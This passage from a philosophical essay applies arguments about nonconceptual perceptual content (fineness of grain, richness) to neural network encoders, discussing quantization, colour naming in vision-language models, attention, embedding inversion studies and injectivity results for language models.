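Some networks would have the kind of limit Heck describes. In a convolutional network, a layer might combine each pixel only with its immediate neighbours. After L such layers, a unit depends on an area 2L + 1 pixels wide. If the network does not shrink the image, no unit can depend on two pixels 100 apart until layer 50. The earlier layers therefore cannot represent those pixels as the same colour, although they might do so for adjacent ones. A transformer can compare any two patches in its first layer, so it has no such built-in limit. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it represents sameness of colour equally well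 at every distance.

### Is activation space continuous?

For a network, Evans's argument might begin with continuity:

1. Activation space is continuous, so an encoder can give different vectors to shades that differ by any amount, however small.
2. These vectors represent the shades.
3. The system has concepts for only some of them.
4. So the system can be in states that represent shades for which it has no concept.

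As in the human case, a conclusion about the kind of content would require a further premise.

The first premise is false of computers, because they store every number in a fixed number of bits. A common format, bfloat16, uses one bit for the sign, eight for a power of two and seven for the digits after the leading 1. From 1 up to but not including 2, the seven bits allow 128 values, spaced 1/128 apart. The spacing doubles between 2 and 4, and shrinks to 1/512 between 0.25 and 0.5.

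This is still precise enough to distinguish the two reds. In bfloat16, A's second number of 0.20 becomes about 0.2002 and B's 0.26 becomes about 0.2598, and 55 other values lie between them. Sixteen bits allow at most 65,536 different values per number, so a vector of 768 numbers can take at most 65,536⁷⁶⁸ values. Image colours are also finite in number, since an ordinary image file gives each pixel one of 256 values for each of red, green and blue, which allows 256³ = 16,777,216 colours. An encoder that always gives the same image the same vector can therefore produce at most 16,777,216 different vectors for plain patches of a fixed size, however precise its numbers are.

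The argument requires that the encoder distinguish more shades than the system has concepts for. A finite encoder can do that, so the argument does not need continuity. Continuity would not be enough either, because an encoder that registered only brightness could vary smoothly and still give the same vector to two different reds of equal brightness.

Engineers often round activations further to save memory, a practice called quantization. Eight bits allow 256 values per number, and four bits allow 16. Many networks work almost as well with eight-bit activations, but four-bit activations more often reduce accuracy unless engineers take special care. The loss depends on the network, the task and the range the values must cover, so there is no general limit on how far activations can be rounded.

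Whether the two reds stay distinct depends on both the number of values and the range they cover. If 256 values are evenly spaced from −4 to 4, A's second number becomes about 0.204 and B's about 0.267, so they remain different. With only 16 values over that range, both become about 0.27. If one unusually large activation widens the range to −100 to 100, both become about 0.39 even with 256 values.

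An engineer who tests the quantized encoder only on recognising kettles may not notice this loss, because its accuracy may stay the same even though A and B now have identical vectors. Good performance after quantization shows that the task did not require the lost differences, not that the original vectors lacked them.

Later layers can also remove a difference without rounding. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.30 from the second number and, as many networks do, replaces negative results with zero. A gives −0.10 and B gives −0.04, so both become zero. If this layer is the only one that takes the vector as input, nothing uses the difference between the shades, and premise 2 fails for them.

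### How many reds the encoder separates

We can use the same example to count shades. Suppose the encoder's second number runs from 0.02 for the most purple red to 0.44 for the most orange one. bfloat16 has 574 values in this range, but not all of them are useful for telling shades apart, because camera noise, image compression and the position of the patch also change the number by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01.

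The matching component picks the sample with the nearest vector, so if the samples' second numbers are 0.06 apart, it picks the wrong sample when the random change exceeds 0.03. The table assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution and that each red has a sample on each side.

| Distance between samples | Number of reds | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 8 | 0.3% |
| 0.04 | 11 | 5% |
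| 0.02 | 22 | 32% |

The number of reds the encoder separates depends on how many mistakes we allow. We also cannot count them by grouping patches that the encoder fails to tell apart, because it can barely distinguish patches 0.01 apart between 0.20 and 0.26, but it easily distinguishes 0.20 from 0.26. The same problem arises in counting the shades that people can see.

A real encoder may spread a shade over many numbers. Suppose two reds differ by 0.01 in each of 100 numbers, and each number has an independent random change of 0.01. One number distinguishes the reds poorly, but the sums of all 100 differ by 1.00, with a random change of only 0.10. Looking at one number at a time can therefore make an encoder's grain seem much coarser than it is. Adding the numbers helps less if, for example, dimmer light shifts them all together.

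If the system's only words are "purplish red", "red" and "orange red", and it has no other way to think about shades, the encoder distinguishes more reds than the system has concepts for. But a designer could remove this mismatch by adding a few words.

In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared about 50 real encoders with human colour discrimination. Around each of 18 reference colours, at four levels of saturation, they drew an ellipse containing the colours that people cannot distinguish from the reference. They then sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 nearby colours outside it. Of these 500, they selected the 250 whose vectors were most similar to that of the reference. The score was the number of colours in both the ellipse and the selection, divided by the number in at least one of them.

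The best encoder scored about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing 250 colours at random would score about 0.33 (125/375), because about 125 of them would be from the ellipse. A score of 0.22 means an overlap of only about 90 colours. It is hard to see why real encoders would do worse than chance, since the colours closest to the reference are all inside the ellipse. The calculation may have differed from the published description, so the scores are weak evidence about how human-like the encoders are.

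The test also does not measure how small a difference an encoder can register, because it always selects 250 colours. The similarity maps are more useful. Ehab and colleagues report that OpenCLIP models, which learn from captions, produced smooth, spread-out patterns that de-emphasised small colour differences, while DINOv2, which learns without captions, produced sharper ones. This fits the idea that training on captions puts little pressure on an encoder to preserve differences between reds. To measure an encoder's grain, a researcher would have to bring two shades closer together until a component that reads the vectors could no longer reliably separate them.

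### Colour words and colour codes

Real models use more colour words than our example does. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed models 957 plain colours and asked them to name each one 100 times. Just 21 terms that all the models used made up 67.7 per cent of the answers. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 also used "light blue" and "dark blue".

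The table gives their results for percentage agreement with human colour names and for consistency. The second-to-last column counts the names that a model gave to at least one colour in half or more of its 100 answers, and the last column counts those it gave in all 100. The agreement figures come from InternVL2.5 and the consistency figures from InternVL3.

| Model | 111 typical colours | 330 colours | Names used in at least half of answers | Names used in all answers |
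|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V | 100 | 76–78 | 30 | 24 |
| InternVL | 94 | 70–74 | 48 | 29 |
| Molmo | 98 | 82–83 | 34 | 8 |
| JanusPro | 98 | 81 | 37 | 2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88 | 64–66 | 24 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83 | 65 | 14 | 2 |

JanusPro and Qwen2.5 often used terms outside the shared 21, but gave few names with complete consistency. This inconsistency doesn't show that they fail Kelly's condition, because their word choice was partly random. A model might call the same patch "light blue" and then "sky blue" while registering its colour in the same way. Free naming also shows which words a model tends to use, not how many it could apply if asked.

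*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks?* (2025) tested whether models could pick out a colour patch from a person's description. The largest Qwen model came close to human accuracy, but the smallest Janus model was right only 36 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most models did worst when the colours were similar. The difficulty could lie in the encoder, in the words or in how the model connects the two.

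A language model can also use colour codes. A 24-bit code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, usually as six hexadecimal digits. For example, #C81E1E means (200, 30, 30) and #C8281E means (200, 40, 30), a slightly more orange red. In *ColorGPT* (2025), a language model read a description and produced palettes of five colours, with a word and a code for each colour.

Hex codes can name all 16,777,216 colours that a pixel in an ordinary image can have. An encoder can produce no more than that many vectors for plain patches, so a model with the codes has at least as many names as its encoder has shades. It does not have to learn the codes one by one, just as people can understand a large number they have never seen before. It may also be able to infer that a #C8281E kettle is more orange than a #C81E1E door. If Evans's question is whether there are enough concepts,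 such a model may have enough.

People can learn the same codes, so this applies to them too. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Pete Mandik's *Color-Consciousness Conceptualism* (2012) defends the view that people's colour experience is no finer than the concepts they can apply to it, even when demonstrative concepts are excluded. But a code does little to help people think about a shade they see unless they can connect the two. Someone may understand "#C8281E" on a paint tin without being able to pick out the paint by looking. Similarly, *ColorGPT*'s palettes show that a language model can write codes, but they don't show that it can accurately assign codes to colours in images.

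Codes may capture something that "that colour" misses. In a separate argument from 2001, Kelly described a wall partly in sunlight. It looks the same colour all over, but the sunlit part looks different from the rest. Kelly argued that "that colour" cannot capture this difference, because it refers to the same colour in both places. Peacocke replied that concepts of lighting can capture it. In a photograph, the codes for the two parts would differ, because they record the light that reached the camera rather than the colour of the paint.

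A model that read colour codes perfectly might still not need them to register shades, and the same might be true of the largest of the three nested systems, which received colour codes from a program. Codes undermine the claim that the system has too few concepts, but not necessarily the claim that its states are independent of concepts.

### Attention as a way of pointing

A multimodal model may also have something closer to McDowell's "that shade". For each image patch i, the language model stores two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. When it processes a later word, an attention head computes a query q from that word and gives the patch the weight

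exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ),

leaving out a scaling factor. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the values preserve the encoder's second number. If the head gives B's patch a weight of 0.95 and A's patch 0.05, it retrieves 0.95 × 0.26 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.257, which is very close to B's shade. It can do this without a word for the shade, and it could retrieve A's shade instead by giving most of the weight to A's patch. If it gave each patch a weight of 0.5, it would retrieve 0.23, which singles out neither shade.

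Such a system could meet Kelly's condition more easily than a person can, because stored vectors do not fade. In our example, A and B are 0.06 apart and the random change is 0.01, the same ratio as for the two paint chips. If the model compares the retrieved number with that of a new patch, it can identify the patch's shade about 98 per cent of the time, however much text comes in between, because storage adds no error. Kelly's argument relies on a gap between telling shades apart and recognising them again, and in this system that gap would nearly disappear.

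It would return if an engineer deleted the stored values to save memory, or quantized them so coarsely that A and B became the same. The model might also fail to use what it has stored, as the models Fu and colleagues tested often failed to use the information from their encoders.

McDowell and Brewer could object that a model with the image's keys and values still available is in effect looking at the sample, like someone who keeps the paint chip in her hand. But the stored vectors are states of the model, and in that respect they resemble a memory. A researcher could have the model discuss patch B, delete the image's keys and values, and then ask which of several new patches has that shade. If the model still chose correctly, its later activations would have carried the shade without the stored sample. She could also ask it to imagine a kettle of that shade and choose a matching door, to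 test whether it can use the capacity in new combinations.

Heck's priority argument is easy to apply here, because the encoder produces B's vector before any attention head points to it. Brewer's reply is still possible if only attention uses the information about shade. Attention might then be what makes the vector represent B's shade, so the representation would not exist before the pointing. But in the original example, the matching component already uses the shade to pick a sample, and there is no language model that could form the demonstrative concept *that shade*. If training gave the vector the function of registering shade for that component, the vector represents B's shade without any demonstrative concept, and McDowell's reply does not defeat the case for state nonconceptualism.

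## The argument from richness

A woman who glances at a stove may see a red kettle, a wooden spoon, a tiled wall and a gas flame, but judge only that the kettle is on the stove. Her experience seems to contain far more than her judgement. This richness differs from fineness of grain, which concerns small differences in a single property. A thermometer that reads to a thousandth of a degree is very fine-grained but not rich, because it registers only temperature. A surveyor's form with 200 yes-or-no questions about a house is rich but coarse-grained.

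### The argument in steps

Suppose an encoder produces an embedding of a photograph of the stove, and a classifier reads the label "kettle" from it. The argument from richness is then:

1. The embedding carries information about many properties of the scene at once.
2. The embedding represents those properties.
3. Any single judgement that the system draws from the embedding, such as "kettle", represents far fewer.
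4. So the embedding's content is not the content of any judgement drawn from it.
5. If a state's content is not that of any judgement drawn from it, it differs in kind from the content of judgements.
6. So the embedding's content differs in kind from the content of judgements.

Premise 5 is false because, as Speaks points out, two judgements can also differ in richness. The judgement that the kettle is red, the spoon is wooden and the wall is tiled has more content than the judgement that the kettle is red.

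A nonconceptualist could fall back on the state claim, but richness supports that claim less than grain does. In Evans's argument, each additional shade seems to need its own concept, whereas concepts of separate properties can be combined. Someone with 20 concepts, each of which either applies to a scene or doesn't, can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of scene. A state can therefore be very rich even though its bearer has every concept needed to specify it.

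The main objection to the argument is to premise 2. A forensic laboratory can recover a typist's fingerprints from a letter, but the letter is not about her fingers. Similarly, information that a researcher can recover from an activation is not part of its content unless later processing uses that information and the activation can be wrong. Freiesleben includes a test of use in his account of learned concepts. A part of a model represents a concept only if removing or manipulating that part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

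### Recovering texts from embeddings

The best-known evidence of richness comes from embeddings of text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover a text from its embedding e when they could use the encoder φ but not look inside it. They searched for the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e),

the similarity between its embedding and the target. Their method, Vec2Text, first uses a trained network to guess the text. It then embeds the guess, and a second network proposes a correction based on the guess, the two embeddings and the difference between them. The method repeats this step up to 50 times.

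*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied Vec2Text to newer commercial embeddings, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. The table gives some results from both studies, which are not directly comparable because Elaasar and Lopes used a simpler search and allowed only five corrections.

| Study | Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
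| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | 26.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI 3-small | Health-related instructions | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI 3-small | General instructions | 24.5% |

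An embedding has enough bits to encode a short text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, specifying one token takes about 15 bits, so specifying 32 tokens takes at most about 480. A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each total 12,288 bits.

These percentages also depend on the recovery method. For the Wikipedia passages, 50 corrections alone recovered 40.6 per cent exactly, but keeping several candidate texts at each step raised this to 92.0 per cent from the same embeddings. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. High rates may partly reflect what the recovery networks have learned about which texts are likely, rather than information in the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that common phrasings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health-related instructions easier to recover.

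Still, the embeddings clearly encode more than a text's topic. Vec2Text recovered 89 per cent of the full names in the clinical notes, which had invented names in place of the real ones. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and also recovered some passwords from a leaked collection with entries such as "lamborghin1". Such strings have little meaning, so the embeddings must preserve something about spelling.

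Most of this detail fails the test of use when the embeddings serve a search engine. Morris and colleagues added random noise to GTR-base's embeddings and measured performance on 15 search tasks. A small amount of noise reduced search performance by only about 2 per cent but cut the score for overlap between the original and recovered texts to 13 per cent of its previous value. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding embeddings to eight bits had a similar effect. The search engine evidently relies on larger differences between embeddings than the ones that preserve exact wording. For that system, an embedding may represent what a passage is about without representing its exact wording.

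Another component could use the wording, for example to detect copied sentences. The same embedding would then meet a condition for representing wording that it doesn't meet in the search engine. The embedding may also contain coarser information that is easier to extract. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the key points of texts without training a separate network for each encoder. The search engine is more likely to use these key points than the wording, although recovering them doesn't show that it uses them.

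### Different prompts, different activations

A stronger claim about richness is that a language model's activations preserve everything in its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last token in standard text-generating models. A function is injective if different inputs always have different outputs.

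Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the activations for two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights for which it isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. Randomly chosen weights therefore have probability zero of falling in the set where it is zero, and training by gradient descent does not move them into that set.

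Suppose a toy network with a single weight w gives one prompt the activation w and another the activation w². The squared distance between the two activations is (w − w²)², which is zero only if w is 0 or 1. A weight drawn at random from all the numbers between −2 and 2 has probability zero of being exactly 0 or 1.

Computers round numbers, so the researchers also looked for collisions, where two prompts produce the same activation. They compared the last activations for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found none when activations were rounded to eight bits, but found some at four bits. With rounding, injectivity cannot hold for every long prompt. Specifying a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take nearly 15,000 bits, but 768 numbers of 16 bits hold only 12,288. Most thousand-token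 prompts would be gibberish, however, and the prompts people write may all have distinct activations.

The theorem doesn't cover vision encoders, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave as an open problem. An encoder that compresses a 224-by-224-pixel image into 768 numbers of two bytes each must give some images the same embedding, because the image has 150,528 one-byte colour values and the embedding has only 1,536 bytes. This doesn't guarantee that any two ordinary photographs share an embedding.

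Injectivity doesn't support premise 2, because it also holds for a network with random weights, whose activations have no function. Similarly, a serial number identifies a car without representing its colour, even though someone with the manufacturer's records could use it to look the colour up. The recovery algorithm in the study works somewhat like that lookup. It runs the model on one candidate token at a time and keeps the one whose activation matches. It recovered all 100 prompts it was tested on with GPT-2 Small, but it needed the activation at every position, not just the last.

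Recovering a long text from a single activation is much harder. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several networks and trained a decoder to reconstruct 512 tokens from each network's last activation. For transformers, the decoder identified 5.0 per cent of tokens from a language model, 4.7 per cent from an untrained network and 33.5 per cent from an autoencoder, which had been trained to reproduce its own input. Badger argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make a language model store the rest in an accessible form. This is compatible with the theorem, because two activations can differ even if a decoder cannot learn what the difference means.

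Premise 3 also has a problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that a small change to the proof extends the result from activations to the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. If those probabilities also identify the prompt, the activation carries no more information about it than the model's full output does. The contrast between a rich state and a poor judgement then appears only when the model picks one token and discards the probabilities.

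### What concept labels leave out

Graded outputs designed to stand for concepts can also carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for each concept on a list, such as *red* and *metal*, and classifies the image using only those scores. Suppose its task is to tell gas stoves from electric ones, neither of which is on the list. During training, the model might learn to score red kettles 0.91 for *red* when they are on a gas stove and 0.97 when they are on an electric one. The final classifier could then tell the stoves apart by checking whether the score exceeds 0.94.

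Leakage can pass the test of use. If the engineer rounds both scores to 1 and the classifier starts confusing the stoves, the classifier was using the difference between the scores. Training selected that difference because it improved the answers, so it plausibly also has a function and can misrepresent. But this only shows that the score labelled "red" represents more than redness. The extra content could still be that the stove is electric, which a person can believe.

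Sparse autoencoders raise a similar question about activations that no one has labelled in advance. They approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, and researchers label these directions by looking at the inputs that activate them. The residue is the part of the activation that the approximation misses.

In the example of the two reds, suppose a sparse autoencoder has only one relevant direction, (1, 0.25), which researchers label "red". It multiplies this direction by 0.90 for both patches, giving (0.90, 0.225). The residues are (0, −0.025) for A and (0, 0.035) for B, so the whole difference between the shades is in the residue. The approximation still captures 99.86 per cent of B's squared length. A reconstruction score can therefore be high even when the approximation loses the information that a nonconceptualist cares about.

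A researcher could test whether the residue matters by giving the matching component the approximation instead of the original vector. The component would then receive identical vectors for A and B and pick the same sample for both. The residue therefore passes the test of use in this system, though it would fail in a system with only the classifier, whose answer depends on the first number.

Even if a residue passes, what it contains depends on how many directions the researcher allows and how well they fit, as well as on the network, so it is not a nonconceptual remainder in any deep sense. A larger autoencoder might have separate directions for the two shades, and the same information would then move from the residue into labelled features.

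In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) estimated the 128 directions in which small changes to an activation most affected a language model's predictions. Removing these directions from Mistral-7B's activations barely changed the predictions, whereas keeping only these directions ruined them. GPT-2 models showed the opposite pattern, and the estimated directions were unstable in the larger models. Still, the Mistral result is a reason not to treat sensitivity to a small change as proof that a model needs the information in that direction.

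### What an embedding of fixed size can express

An embedding may carry enough information to identify a text but still be unable to express all of the text's relations to other texts. Suppose a search engine represents four documents as vectors of length 1 that point north, east, south and west. It represents each query as another vector of length 1 and returns the two closest documents. It can return north and east, but it can never return north and south, because east or west is always closer to the query than one of them. The engine can still tell the documents apart, since their four vectors are all different.

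Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit of this kind. Let there be n documents, and suppose that for every set of k documents some query scores each of them at least 2γ higher than every other document. Then the number of dimensions, d, must satisfy

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. The reason is that queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only so many points can fit in a space of d dimensions at that distance. For a million documents, sets of 100 and γ = 0.1, an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions.

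The researchers also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Two descriptions answer each query. The embedding models they tested struggled to find even 20 per cent of the right descriptions in their top 100 results. In a version with 46 descriptions, the best embedding model found less than 60 per cent of the right descriptions in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received the 46 descriptions as text, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

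The theorem doesn't explain the failures on the small version. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly for the test, 12 dimensions were enough, and the embedding models had between 1,024 and 4,096. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that two later studies also found geometry was not the main difficulty in LIMIT. Badger suggests instead that the embeddings keep too little of each list.

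The number of dimensions in an embedding also limits how accurately it can represent similarity comparisons, such as whether one kettle is more like a second than like a third. According to *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026), an embedding with too few dimensions for a set of such comparisons may have no better guarantee of accuracy than one with a single dimension.

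These results reduce how much content we can attribute to an embedding based on the information recovered from it. If a search engine only compares vectors by similarity, relations that similarity cannot express do not affect its results, even if a better decoder could extract them.

### Could a list of concepts capture everything?

A second objection is that, although activations have rich contents, a long enough list of concepts could specify any of them. The embedding of the stove would then have the content that there is a red kettle, a wooden spoon, a tiled wall and so on, and this content would differ from that of a judgement only in length.

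Text embeddings are an easy case for this objection. When Vec2Text recovers a passage, the recovered words specify everything the embedding was computed from. Images are harder. A list of 50,176 colour codes would specify every pixel of the photograph, but it would describe the input rather than how the embedding presents the scene. On Crane's account of canonical specifications, such a list does not give the embedding's content. A better list would include only what later components use, grouped as those components group it.

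Some recent methods use a language model to describe activations. A researcher inserts an activation into the model's input, in place of a word's vector, and trains the model to answer questions about it. An answer might be that the activation concerns a kettle, or that an earlier part of the text was in French. This can reveal information that no one thought to train a probe for, but a fluent answer may also include details that did not come from the activation. When reconstructing a clinical note, Vec2Text changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson", which is just as plausible as a name.

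One way to check a description is to convert it back into a vector and compare the result with the original, as Vec2Text does at every step. Suppose "a red patch" gives (0.90, 0.22), while B's vector is (0.90, 0.26). The gap of 0.04 shows that the description is incomplete. If "a red patch, slightly towards orange" gives (0.90, 0.26), the longer description captures the shade, at least for a component that responds only to these two numbers. A close match would not show that the description is true of the patch, since the original vector may misrepresent it.

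The words in a description also express the concepts of whoever produces it. A biologist can describe a frog's visual state as representing a small dark object moving to the left without supposing that the frog has the concept *left*. Similarly, a describing model may have concepts that the encoder and the components that use it lack. State nonconceptualism assumes that someone can give such a description. The second objection therefore does not count against the state claim.

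If the model describing an activation is also the one that produced it, its description is evidence that it has the relevant concepts, unless it acquired them when it was trained to describe activations. But the description doesn't establish that the model needed or used those concepts when it produced the activation. Anthropic's experiment on line breaks gives a reason to separate the question of whether a model has a concept from the question of whether it needed or used it.

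### When richness supports the state claim

Suppose an encoder's embedding represents 200 properties, and later components use all of them. If the whole system has concepts for only 50 of these properties, the state claim is true of the system, because its state represents 150 properties for which it has no concept. The missing concepts establish the claim. If the system had all 200 concepts, the same embedding would give the claim no support. Even an embedding that represented just one property would support it if the system lacked that concept. A richer embedding makes missing concepts more likely because it represents more properties for which the system could lack a concept.

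A defender of the content claim might say that perception is necessarily rich. One can judge that there is a kettle without judging anything about its colour, but a colour photograph of a kettle must show some colour. If embeddings were also unable to leave out such detail, they would differ from judgements in structure as well as in the amount of detail they contain.

An embedding doesn't have to retain the colour of an object in a photograph. An engineer can train an encoder to give kettles of every colour the same embedding. In a model such as CLIP, a text encoder can also embed the caption "a kettle", which mentions no colour. Photographs show particular colours because of how cameras work, but an encoder may discard them. So richness on its own establishes neither the state claim nor the content claim. It can strengthen an argument from missing concepts to the state claim, but the content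 claim needs an argument about the structure of what a state represents.
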